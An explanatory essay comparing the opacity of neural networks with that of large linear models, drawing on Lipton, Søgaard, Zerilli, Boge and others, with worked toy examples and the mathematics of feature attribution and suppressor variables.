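# Whether Neural Network Opacity Differs in Kind from That of Older High-Dimensional Models

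## What the question asks and the terms it needs

In machine learning, a model is a formula whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are set by training on examples. A model is opaque if a competent person cannot say why it gives the output it gives, even with every parameter in view. Researchers commonly divide models into readable and opaque ones. The standard examples are logistic regression, a readable statistical method that weights its inputs and adds them up, and the neural network, an opaque model that passes its inputs through layers of intermediate variables. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) describes this division as a convention. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark of sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, still contrasts transparent models with the "black box" of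 deep networks. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a stronger claim in April 2025 when he called people's failure to understand their own AI systems "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student in San Diego, had questioned the convention in a 2015 KDnuggets post, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*. To show how common the contrast was, he searched Google for "neural network black box" and got 2,410,000 results, against 600,000 for the same search with logistic regression, most of which mentioned logistic regression as the readable alternative. His example is a logistic regression that diagnoses diabetes from thousands of inputs. If there were only a handful of inputs, a program could write a sentence about the most important ones, saying that high sugar intake and body mass raised the risk and frequent exercise lowered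 it a little. But if the model has a million features (the field's word for inputs) and the evidence is spread across all of them, as can happen in genomics, a sentence about the few most prominent features would leave out most of what produced the score.

Lipton's conclusion was narrower than his title. He granted that networks may be harder to understand when the inputs are few. He said only that for large datasets with highly correlated inputs, it is not clear that networks are less interpretable than linear models. If he is right, some of a network's opacity comes from the number of its inputs, a problem statisticians faced long before deep learning. The rest would have to come from the layers. Philosophers have their own accounts of where opacity comes from, but much can already be seen from the two formulas.

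### The two kinds of model

A linear model gives each input x a weight w and adds up the results, together with a constant b:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), while the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early learning machine, turns it into a yes or no. An input's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and a reference value, such as the average patient's. The contributions add up exactly to the difference between the patient's score and the reference score, which is a large part of why people call linear models readable.

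A simplified version of the diabetes case has two inputs, sugar intake and exercise, each counted in steps above the average patient. With invented weights, the score is −1 + 0.8 × sugar − 0.5 × exercise. A patient two steps above average on sugar and one step above on exercise gets −1 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, or a probability of about 52%. Sugar contributed +1.6 and exercise −0.5, and together with the constant −1 these fully explain the score.

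A multilayer network, also called a multilayer perceptron, puts intermediate variables between the inputs and the score. Each of these hidden units takes its own weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function g:

hⱼ = g(cⱼ + vⱼ₁x₁ + … + vⱼₙxₙ)

score = b + u₁h₁ + … + uₘhₘ

A common choice for g is max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Deeper networks feed the h values into another layer of the same form. Without g, the layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum.

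Suppose a small network for the same patients has two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, sugar − exercise) and h₂ = max(0, sugar + exercise − 2), and computes score = −1 + 1.5h₁ − 0.4h₂. For the patient above, both units equal 1 and the score is again 0.1. The two models part ways on other patients:

| Sugar | Exercise | Linear score | Network score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
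| 0 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| 0 | 2 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

In the linear model, one more step of exercise lowers every patient's score by 0.5. The same 0.5 drop changes the probability by different amounts, from 52% to 40% for the high-sugar patient and from 18% to 12% for the average one. In the network, the extra step lowers the high-sugar patient's score by 1.9 and does not change the average patient's score. This is an interaction, which means the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

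Exclusive-or is the classic example of a function that a linear score cannot represent with any choice of weights. The score should be positive when exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is on, and negative otherwise. In a linear model with intercept b and weights w₁ and w₂, the scores for "both off" and "both on" add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂, and so do the scores for the two mixed cases. The mixed cases therefore cannot both be positive while the other two are both negative.

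The textbook chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons*, from *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares a linear classifier with a neural network on 784-pixel pictures of garments. The linear classifier gives each pixel a fixed weight for each type of garment, though a bright pixel may belong to a sleeve or a handbag strap, and we can tell which only from the neighbouring pixels. Adding one layer of 256 hidden units raises accuracy from about 84% to about 87% and, with ten types of garment, raises the number of parameters from 7,850 to 203,530. Nobody can hold all the parameters of either model in mind, so size alone does not make their opacity different in kind.

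The same textbook, *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), treats a network's last layer as a linear predictor and the earlier layers as the representation that the predictor uses. On this view, a network contains a linear model whose input variables are learned in training rather than made by a person. A learned feature is an internal variable of this kind, to which nobody has assigned a meaning.

People who want to explain a single output of either model usually ask for a feature attribution or a counterfactual explanation. A feature attribution is a list of numbers that divides one prediction among the inputs. For a linear model, the obvious list is the inputs' contributions. A counterfactual explanation is a set of input changes that would have altered the decision. In the example, one more step of exercise would have moved the patient's output below zero under both models.

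### Three senses of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the term. He distinguished the transparency of the whole model, of its parts and of its training.

*Simulatability* is the strictest sense of transparency. A model has it if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton thinks human capacity is so limited that the disagreement might span only several orders of magnitude. A linear model with a million inputs fails on any such reading, since a single prediction would take eleven and a half days at one multiplication a second. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) mentions a limit as low as two variables for "a person of normal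 cognition". Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically simulatable. A large enough example of any of them could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in their widely used survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, accept the half of this that concerns linear models. They count logistic regression as simulatable only while it is small enough for a person to think of as a whole. But they classify multilayer networks as failing all three senses, whatever their size. That looks too sweeping, since anyone can work through the two-unit network above by hand.

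*Decomposability* requires an intuitive explanation for each part of the model: each input, parameter and calculation. Linear models seem to meet this requirement well, because a weight is naturally read as the strength of an association. Billa and colleagues classify linear and logistic regression as decomposable because, they say, the size and sign of a weight directly indicate an input's contribution. Lipton is more wary, because a weight can depend on which other inputs the model includes. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. The diabetes model will put less weight on sugar intake once its inputs include blood glucose, a much better predictor.

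These examples show that a weight is a poor guide to what causes flu or diabetes. The examples are weaker evidence that the model is opaque, because opacity concerns why the model gives its output, and the vaccination weight, whatever its sign, specifies exactly how the model uses that input.

Lipton's second argument about decomposability concerns the inputs. Deep networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed data that a person can at least recognise. Linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match their accuracy, and a weight means little to someone who doesn't know what its input represents. He argues that choosing between the two therefore often means trading algorithmic transparency, his term for an understood training procedure, against decomposability.

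His evidence comes from Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016), *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*. They predicted 128 diagnoses from the records of 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit in Los Angeles. The records held 13 measurements, such as heart rate and blood glucose, with many gaps. They scored each model by how well it ranked true diagnoses above false ones (micro-averaged AUC, where 1 is perfect and predicting from base rates alone scores 0.713). Logistic regression on hourly readings, with a flag for each missing value, reached 0.824 at best. With 1,040 hand-made summaries in place of the hourly readings, it reached 0.847. The best recurrent network, a type that reads a sequence step by step, reached 0.873 on the hourly readings and flags.

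The linear model is limited in how it can use the flags. If heart rate has weight w and its "missing" flag has weight θ, then switching on the flag has the same effect as filling in the fixed value θ/w for every patient at every moment. A network can treat a missing value differently for a patient who has gone for a walk than for a patient in an emergency. Some of the hand-made inputs, such as how often staff measured a given variable, supply part of what the network can learn without them.

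This is a good case, but it supports Lipton's argument less than he suggests. The linear model came closer to the network's performance but did not match it. The engineered inputs are quantities like the slope of a line through twelve hours of heart-rate readings, and Lipton and colleagues write that they kept the missing-data summaries as simple and intuitive as possible. A clinician would find 1,040 such inputs tedious, but each has a definition that somebody wrote down, unlike the network's hidden units. In his trade-off, Lipton credits networks with decomposability because their inputs are readable, but his own definition also requires readable parameters and calculations. The argument is stronger when an automatic procedure has made the linear model's inputs. The KDnuggets post mentions dimensionality reduction, which compresses many variables into a few composite ones that nobody defined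 individually.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Lipton writes that people understand the shape of a linear model's error surface (the error as a function of the weights) and can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but cannot guarantee this in advance for deep networks. He considers it uncontroversial that linear models are more transparent in this sense, and *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) likewise counts the lack of a unique solution against networks.

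But high-dimensional linear models, those with thousands of inputs or more, often have no unique best solution. If two inputs always carry the same value, weights of 1 and 0 predict exactly as well as weights of 0 and 1. With more inputs than training examples, plain least-squares regression always has infinitely many best solutions. A penalty on the squared weights restores a single answer, and even without one, linear algebra describes the whole set of solutions. Nobody can describe a deep network's solutions nearly as fully, so linear models are still more transparent in this sense. But this kind of transparency is the furthest from the question of opacity, which is about a finished model with all its parameters available to inspect. Lipton remarks in the post that people outside the field who ask for interpretability typically do not mean an analysis of the learning algorithm.

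Lipton's overall conclusion, which he kept in the 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, is that linear models are "not strictly more interpretable" than deep networks. By "strictly" he means in every sense, so his conclusion leaves open whether the two kinds of model are hard to interpret for the same reasons.

### Difference in kind and difference of degree

A difficulty in understanding a neural network marks a difference in kind if it could not arise in a linear model with the same inputs, however many there are. If both models have the difficulty and it grows with size, the difference is one of degree.

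The condition "on the same inputs" is needed because an analyst can give a linear model the product of sugar and exercise as an extra input, and the new model will then treat exercise differently at different levels of sugar. But the analyst has to specify each product, and a model with 1,000 inputs has 499,500 possible pairs, even before counting triples. Polynomial regression, an old method, uses such products, so interactions can distinguish networks from linear models but also occur in models that don't learn their own features.

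Three tests sort the complaints that people bring against networks:

1. *Does a large linear model have the difficulty too?* If it does, the difference is at most one of degree so far. The length of the calculation is a plain case, since a million-input regression already defeats anyone who tries to work through it by hand.

2. *Does the linear remedy carry over?* Two models can share a difficulty and not its cure. When a linear model is too long to read, an analyst can sort the contributions by size and start from the top, although this helps less the more evenly the evidence is spread. The analyst can also retrain with the lasso, a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. And a weight, once read, holds for every patient. It is possible to trace the influence of each input through a network as well, but Lipton warns that the result is only local: move a single pixel, and the map of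 influential pixels may look very different.

3. *Is there an obstacle with no linear counterpart?* A remedy might fail on a network merely because the network is bigger, and that would again be a matter of degree, so it is important to know what blocks it. In a linear model every weight belongs to one of the inputs. In a network most weights belong to quantities that training produced, and before people can say why the score came out as it did, they may have to find out what those quantities track, if they track anything that has a name. With a linear model on the same inputs that task does not arise at any size.

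## Conceptual arguments about where opacity comes from

Philosophers disagree about whether learned features are a separate source of opacity or only another effect of size. Facchini and Termine describe a "received view" among explainable AI researchers that opacity is a by-product of a system's inner complexity and its sub-symbolic nature (its internal variables do not stand for things the way words do). This view leaves open how much each contributes.

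Many of the arguments start from a definition the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in 2009, in his work on computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning everything about the process that bears on whether to accept its result. Nothing in this definition is specific to neural networks. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, paraphrases it and adds that human minds are often opaque to each other in the same sense, and that people can be opaque to themselves. Much of the later disagreement arises because Humphreys's definition does not specify which elements are relevant.

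### Søgaard's argument that size is enough

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, argues that networks are opaque because they are big. He distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it predicts a certain output from a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its parameters came from the training data. A doctor can similarly explain a diagnosis from the input, by pointing to a patch on an X-ray that looks like a tumour, or from past cases, by saying that the symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer.

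Søgaard then considers five properties of nearly all deep networks that other writers have blamed for the networks' opacity. The table shows whether he thinks each property is enough by itself to cause opacity.

| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Calculation with continuous values | No | No |
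| Nonlinearity | Decision boundaries that are not straight | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Parameters with no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Training on small batches in a random order | No | Yes, unless the order provably makes no difference |

Søgaard looks for the cause of opacity by starting with a small model that everyone considers transparent, adding one property, and asking whether the model has become opaque. One of his reviewers pointed out that this applies John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares cases that differ in a single respect. He rejects the reverse approach, removing a property from a network to see whether it becomes transparent, because opacity may have several causes. If a book is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences, shortening the sentences will not make it easy.

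His transparent models are a small decision tree and a small naive Bayes classifier. The tree, a nested set of if-else questions, puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class, and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other. This is a form of the exclusive-or problem, which no linear model can solve, yet the tree is easy to follow, so nonlinearity is not enough to make a model opaque. Naive Bayes is a linear model whose weights come from counting how often each input value occurs in each class. It calculates with probabilities, which are continuous, so continuity is not enough either.

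A short sequence of nonlinear steps can still be followed, though less easily than a single step. Søgaard gives an example with two steps. The first turns a number x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it alone. The second multiplies the result by 4 and adds 3, but only if the result is above 15. With a little work, we can see that values up to 15 come out unchanged, values between 15 and 30 come out as 4x + 3, and larger values come out as 12x + 19. A longer sequence would be harder to follow, but Søgaard attributes that to its length, which is a matter of size.

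Søgaard's main example for instrumentality, the use of variables with no defined meaning, is mass. To calculate momentum, a physicist multiplies mass by velocity, and mass is itself the product of volume and density. Søgaard argues that a hidden unit that combines two inputs is no more complicated. This example is weak because physicists know what mass is. His other example, clustering, is better. People usually consider clustering methods transparent, although the groups they form need not match any familiar category. The diabetes network's first hidden unit, max(0, sugar − exercise), also supports him, because it is easy to see what the unit measures even though it has no name.

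His example of opacity from size is a naive Bayes classifier with millions or billions of parameters. He expects many machine learning researchers to deny that it is opaque, since they could inspect each weight and pick out the inputs that matter. He replies that many problems have no sparse solution, meaning one in which a few inputs decide the outcome. Suppose the classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative. A 50-word review might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a 100-word review eight and four. We can explain the second decision, very crudely, by saying that these eight words outweigh those four. At 5,000 words, the same proportions give 400 positive words and 200 negative ones, far more than short-term memory can hold.

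The same giant classifier is not training-opaque, because each weight comes from a simple count that anyone could repeat. Training-opacity comes from incremental training. The perceptron's final weights can depend heavily on the order of its training examples, so it is training-opaque despite being linear, and even a network with two parameters would be. Søgaard argues that a model's history does not affect its inference-opacity, because a random initialisation could in principle produce the same parameters without any training. His argument about training-opacity reveals no difference in kind between neural networks and older models, since a linear model can be training-opaque too.

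Søgaard concludes that "Nothing about the DNN model opacity is unique to DNNs" (deep neural networks). As a remedy, he proposes approximating a large network with a smaller model, which he accepts will be less faithful to the original. He admits that existing methods need much improvement. Some can remove 95% of a network's parameters with only a small loss of performance, but a network with a million parameters would still have 50,000 left.

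### What the test can miss

The film-review example shows that a linear model can be hard to read, but it is less clear that the classifier is opaque. If "eight words outweigh four" explains the decision about the short review, "400 words outweigh 200" seems to explain the one about the long review about as well. An analyst could also add up the weights of the words about the acting and of those about the plot, and these subtotals would be exact because a linear model's contributions add up. Søgaard is right that the classifier is opaque if saying why it made a decision means having every relevant word in mind, a demanding standard for which he cites Humphreys. If an accurate summary is enough, the classifier is opaque only when its inputs do not fall into groups that mean anything to people.

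A more serious problem is that testing one property at a time can miss effects that appear only when properties are combined. Nonlinearity and learned features, for example, might add no opacity to a small model but a lot to a large one. Søgaard anticipates this objection and gives two replies.

He first replies that many deep networks lack some of the five properties. Some have binary parameters, and others omit the nonlinear function between layers. All the relevant networks are large, instrumental and incremental, but so are other models that people usually call transparent, such as online random forests (collections of decision trees that update as new data arrive). However, the networks without a nonlinear function are poor evidence for his view, because an analyst can multiply their layers together to get one weight per input. Ordinary networks can't be simplified this way, which suggests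 that nonlinearity does matter once a model is large.

Søgaard's second reply is that he has found no model in the literature that is both small and inference-opaque, and he offers the "bold empirical hypothesis" that none exists. Some small networks have proved hard to decode, but even if the hypothesis were true, it would not answer the objection, which is about large models. Søgaard already counts the giant naive Bayes classifier as opaque, so adding interactions or learned features to it cannot change its classification. To find out whether they make it more opaque, we would have to compare a large linear model with an equally large network and treat opacity as a matter of degree.

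Søgaard acknowledges that he has not proved that size is the only sufficient source of inference-opacity. His argument therefore supports the claim that networks share one source of opacity with large linear models, but not the claim that nothing about their opacity is unique to them. Even if nothing about it were unique, networks could still differ in kind from linear models. Søgaard notes that people also commonly call kernel support vector machines and stacked ensembles inference-opaque, and these nonlinear models may share with networks a difficulty that no linear model has.

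### Inspecting a model part by part

*Explaining machine learning decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of access to a model. Every model that runs on a computer is *tractable*, because its calculations are explicit. A model is *fathomable* if a person can contemplate all of it at once, which Lipton calls simulatability. In between, a model is *intelligible* if a person can inspect it part by part, even if they cannot take in the whole. On this account, a large linear model is intelligible but not fathomable, and a deep network is neither. Zerilli calls the network's opacity "categorically different" from the difficulty of reading a complex linear model.

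Zerilli says that a model stays intelligible as long as it is linear. Søgaard objects that some nonlinear models are obviously intelligible, such as one that takes the probability from a small naive Bayes classifier and returns "confident" if it is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. But Zerilli's claim doesn't imply that every nonlinear model is unintelligible, and his own list of intelligible models includes long rule lists, boosted decision trees and random forests, none of which is linear.

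Another of Søgaard's objections, which is harder to answer, is that a neural network can be translated into a decision tree that gives the same outputs, so it is unclear why the network should be less open to inspection than the tree. The two-unit diabetes network shows how the translation works. For any one patient, each hidden unit is either off, and outputs zero, or on, and passes its sum through. As long as the same units are on, the network behaves exactly like a linear model with one weight for sugar and one for exercise. A tree can branch on whether each unit is on and then apply the appropriate linear model. Two units give four on-off patterns, few enough for anyone to write down.

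A network with 256 hidden units, such as the garment classifier in *Dive into Deep Learning*, could have as many as 2²⁵⁶ patterns, a number with 78 digits, though real pictures may produce only a tiny fraction of them. A linear model of any size uses one set of weights for every case. Adding inputs makes that set longer, while adding hidden units to a network can multiply the number of sets. Søgaard comes close to this point in a footnote, where he says that parameters can play more or less complex roles and that depth adds complexity by creating more interactions. He nevertheless attributes the resulting opacity to size. The word can reasonably cover both having a long set of weights and having many sets, but these are different difficulties. No linear model can have the second, even if it only becomes serious when a network is large.

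Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, explains why part-by-part inspection works so well for linear models. They are additive, so we can work out what each input contributes and then add up the results. They are also linear in each input, so the same change in an input has the same effect whatever its starting value. A generalised additive model keeps only the first property, because it gives each input its own curve instead of a single weight. We can still study the inputs one at a time, but we have to look at the whole curve, since the same increase in exercise, for example, may matter more at some levels than at others. In a network with interactions, we cannot study the inputs separately without losing something.

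Räz accepts Lipton's point that people may lose their overall grasp of a linear model with many inputs, but he replies that every class of model becomes less interpretable as the number of inputs rises. He treats understanding as a matter of degree, which avoids the weakness in Søgaard's yes-or-no test. On this view, a large linear model can be hard to understand and a network with the same inputs can be even harder.

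Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) take an intermediate position in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*. They say that the models scientists now train do not differ substantially in nature from traditional statistical models such as linear regression, and that the only relevant differences are the number of dimensions and nonlinearity. High dimensionality prevents scientists from drawing the model as a line or a plane, and nonlinearity prevents them from writing it as a weighted sum. No one can draw a linear model with thousands of inputs, but its equation still gives the effect of every input.

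Zerilli's account of the difference is less clear than his terminology. He says that linear models are obscure only because of practical limits on human attention and memory, whereas the opacity of networks is in a sense "in principle". But he explains this by saying that it is *practically* impossible to disentangle the effects of many interacting inputs, which sounds like another practical limit. He also compares networks to what the psychologist David Marr called Type 2 theories, which describe processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". A linear model with a million unrelated weights may also have no description shorter than the list of its weights, but it has no interactions, so interaction is a better basis for Zerilli's distinction than the lack of a shorter description.

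*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that what a network represents is largely a property of the whole and does not break down into stable, local pieces. If so, this is another reason why inspecting a network's parts might fail, since a single hidden unit would often contain nothing to understand. Whether actual networks are like this is partly an empirical question, and the argument would be much weaker if researchers could find local features with stable meanings.

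### Not knowing what a network has learned

The philosopher of science Florian Boge argued in 2022 that deep learning involves two kinds of opacity. The first concerns *how* a network learns, and he considers it continuous with the opacity of computer simulations. The second, which he considers special to deep learning, concerns *what* the network has learned, meaning which features of the data account for its success.

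His main example is from particle physics. In 2014, physicists compared deep networks with shallow networks and boosted decision trees on simulated collision data. Some inputs were close to the detector's readings, such as the momentum of a particle track. Others were quantities that physicists had calculated from those readings, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before reaching the detector. The shallow networks and trees did much better when they had the calculated quantities. Given the readings alone, the deep networks did better than either, and adding the calculated quantities improved their performance only modestly. The physicists concluded that the deep networks were learning the information in the calculated quantities from the readings.

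In 2018, another group tested what a network was using to recognise a new particle. They removed the information about one physical quantity at a time from the data and observed how much worse the network performed. In one version of the task, removing the particle's mass reduced the network to guessing. In the other, this happened only when the group also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles emerged. The group learned what the network relied on without studying its weights or its training, which is why Boge thinks that the two kinds of opacity are independent. But these physicists already knew which quantities to test. Boge worries that a discovery made with a network might depend on a feature for which scientists do not yet have a concept.

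A linear model has a smaller version of this problem. Its score combines many inputs, and it might predict well because the score happens to track something nobody has named. The physicists' method of removing information would be useful there too. But a linear model computes only one such combination for each output, and its weights specify exactly how. A deep network can compute thousands and build some out of others. Boge's claim is therefore too strong if he means that linear models don't have this problem at all. Still, the task he identifies is much larger for networks, and the part that concerns intermediate features has no counterpart in linear models.

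Boge and Søgaard also ask somewhat different questions. Boge mostly asks whether scientists can use a network to understand the world, while Søgaard asks whether they can understand the network. Søgaard remarks that if Boge is right that deep learning is special, opacity about what was learned must differ subtly from inference-opacity, since other models have inference-opacity too. He does not try to say what the difference is.

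Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes a similar gap. He says that a network is fully transparent as mathematics, since we can inspect every weight, but that people generally cannot interpret the mathematics in terms of what it models. In a simple linear regression, by contrast, each variable corresponds to something observed. Duede relies on the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), who distinguished the transparency of an algorithm, of its implementation and of a particular run on a computer. A model's algorithm is transparent in her sense if we can establish the high-level rules that turn its inputs into outputs. Duede says networks fail this condition because they develop their algorithm during training.

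A large linear model seems to have a high-level rule, which is to add up the weighted inputs, though one could object that "add up these million weighted inputs" is no more high-level than "apply these layers in order". If the rule must also explain why some inputs get large weights and others small ones, the linear model may not have one. Creel's distinction best supports a difference in kind when the network has learned a procedure that its formula does not reveal.

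Duede also argues that opacity matters less in discovery than in justification. Mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of knots, called the signature, from their geometric properties. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the mathematicians had reason to think the signature and the geometric properties were connected. They then identified the three inputs that most affected the network's performance and used them to formulate a conjecture. They could look for a proof by ordinary means, so they did not need to understand the network. This may be a good reason to worry less about opacity in some kinds of research, but it doesn't show whether a network is opaque in a different way from a linear model.

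Recent work still uses Boge's distinction. In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge still holds that there seems to be a new dimension of opacity unique to AI systems. In the 2026 paper *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, Gim applies the distinction to explanation methods and argues that many of them make a network's computation more visible but leave what it has learned largely unresolved. If Gim is right, a method can reduce one kind of opacity without resolving the other, which is hard to reconcile with the view that size is the only problem.

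*Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues that the parts of a network lack meaning because of how people use it. Scientists normally have to interpret a model to some extent before it represents anything, and the paper argues that they don't do this when they use a generic network. It proposes that building theoretical constraints into a network's architecture could supply some of the missing meaning. This suggests that networks may not always be merely instrumental, since people can sometimes give the parts a meaning in advance.

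### Labels that do not explain

In a 2022 post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth questioned the belief that models based on logic, probability or causality are readable in a way that networks are not. He discussed a diagram in the style of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causal models. In it, the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. The mathematics does not depend on the words that make the diagram look easy to understand. If we replaced "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings, the model would work exactly as before, but we would have no idea what it was about.

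Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting a model's internal variables to things in the world, for example by finding a neuron that reliably responds to trees. A programmer who labels a node "tree" has not shown that the node reliably represents trees, and checking this is as hard as it would be for a neuron. He suggests that we are lucky to have networks, because their lack of labels makes our ignorance obvious.

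One commenter on the post agreed with the main point but thought the title was too strong. If a probabilistic model needs 5 unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and a network needs 5,000, it is fair to call the probabilistic model more interpretable, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in any useful sense. Another commenter doubted that probabilistic models would usually be so much smaller. They can be small if people already understand the process well enough to constrain the model, or if the data are so noisy that a simple model extracts all the information they contain. Otherwise, the commenter expected flexible probabilistic models to need about as many parameters as networks.

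The argument is persuasive about internal nodes that a programmer has named by hand, but less so about ordinary linear models, which have no internal nodes. The label "sugar intake" belongs to an input, and we know what it refers to because somebody measured it. A network trained on the same patients would have the same label on the same input. Removing the labels would make both models harder to understand, but once they were restored, only the network would still have variables that needed interpreting. The exception is a linear model whose inputs come from an automatic procedure, as in Lipton's example of dimensionality reduction. The names people give such inputs may be no more reliable than Wentworth's "tree".

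### What conceptual analysis cannot settle

Some of the disagreement is about what "opacity" means. Beisbart (2026) suggests that we can use it as an umbrella term for the various things people find difficult about machine learning, or reserve it for one specific problem that helps explain those difficulties. If it is an umbrella term, Søgaard can be right that size makes linear models opaque and Boge can be right that learned features create another difficulty. If we reserve it for one problem, we have to choose between them, but the other difficulty would remain.

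Other parts of the disagreement are about facts. Räz says that every class of model becomes harder to understand as the number of inputs grows, but this leaves open how quickly. Only experiments can show whether people lose track of a network sooner than a linear model with the same inputs. Søgaard says that deep networks often learn nearly linear functions in practice. If that is true of a particular network, its interactions may matter little for most predictions, and researchers can measure whether they do. How much Boge's second kind of opacity matters depends on how often networks learn features that people can recognise and name, which researchers can find out only by looking inside trained networks.

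## The mathematics of attributing a prediction to its inputs

There is an exact way to divide a linear model's prediction among its inputs, and the result is usually enough to work out the rest of the model. There is no such guarantee for neural networks. But correlated inputs cause some of the best-known problems with feature attributions, in linear models as well as in networks.

### Contributions in a linear model

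If the reference value of each input is its average m, then the contribution of input j is

φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ)

Subtracting the average patient's score from this patient's score cancels the constant and leaves the difference between the two weighted sums, which is exactly the sum of the contributions.

The Shapley value is a more general method that works for any model. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the 1950s as a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To apply it to a prediction, we start with the average score, which is our best estimate when we know none of the patient's values. We then reveal the values one at a time and credit each input with the resulting change in the expected score. The credit can depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. A popular family of methods called SHAP calculates or approximates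 these averages.

In the linear diabetes model, the score is −1 + 0.8 × sugar − 0.5 × exercise, and both inputs have an average of zero. For the patient who is two steps above average on sugar and one on exercise, revealing sugar first moves the expected score from −1 to 0.6, and revealing exercise then moves it to 0.1. Revealing exercise first moves it from −1 to −1.5, and revealing sugar then moves it to 0.1. In both orders, sugar gets +1.6 and exercise gets −0.5, which are their contributions to the score.

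The order makes no difference with more inputs either. Revealing input j always replaces wⱼmⱼ with wⱼxⱼ and leaves the other terms unchanged, so the Shapley value averages identical changes. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives a proof for linear regression with independent inputs, and *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) gives the corresponding result for linear models with several outputs. Independence matters because otherwise learning one of a patient's values could change what we expect the others to be.

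We can also recover the model from the attributions. Dividing each contribution by the input's distance from its mean gives the model's weights, 1.6/2 = 0.8 and −0.5/1 = −0.5, and the constant then follows from the score. So one patient's attributions, inputs and score, together with the averages, are enough to predict the score of every other patient. The exception is an input at its mean, which contributes zero whatever its weight, so we would need a second patient with a different value for that input to find the weight.

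All of this remains true with a million inputs. The list of contributions is as long as the list of weights and no easier to read, but it omits nothing about the model.

### Inputs that carry no information about the target

Even a weight that is known exactly is easy to misread. Suppose a model has to predict a signal from two inputs, x₁ = signal + noise and x₂ = noise. The best score is x₁ − x₂, which cancels the noise, even though x₂ on its own carries no information about the signal. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out that if we read the weights, 1 and −1, as measures of importance, the two inputs seem to matter equally.

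Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable, because it improves predictions without being predictive itself. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease whose prevalence could be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model can predict the disease better by subtracting the part of blood pressure that age accounts for. If a patient's blood pressure is 3 units above average and age accounts for 1 of them, blood pressure contributes +3 and age contributes −1, for a score of 2, even though age is unrelated to the disease.

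A suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative input. In another of their examples, the noise in x₁ has standard deviation s₁, the suppressor has standard deviation s₂, and the two have correlation c. The best linear model gives the suppressor −c × s₁/s₂ times the weight of x₁. If s₁ is 4, s₂ is 1 and c is 0.9, the suppressor's weight is −3.6 times that of x₁. Part of this effect comes from units, since the model has to scale up the suppressor to cancel the noise. Comparing contributions instead of weights removes the effect of units, but the suppressor's contributions are still typically almost as large as those of the informative input.

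Haufe and other colleagues proposed a correction in 2014, which they called the pattern. Instead of the weight of an input, the pattern uses the covariance between the input and the model's output, a measure of how much the two vary together. As *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) explains, for a linear model we can get it by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. If the signal and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1, then x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The calculation is

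pattern for x₁ = 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

pattern for x₂ = 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

This is because the output is the signal, and x₂ doesn't vary with it. The zero depends on the signal and the noise being independent, but not on their variances being equal.

The pattern identifies inputs that are related to the model's prediction, but the weights specify how the model calculates it. Using the pattern (1, 0) as weights would give the patient a score of 3 instead of 2.

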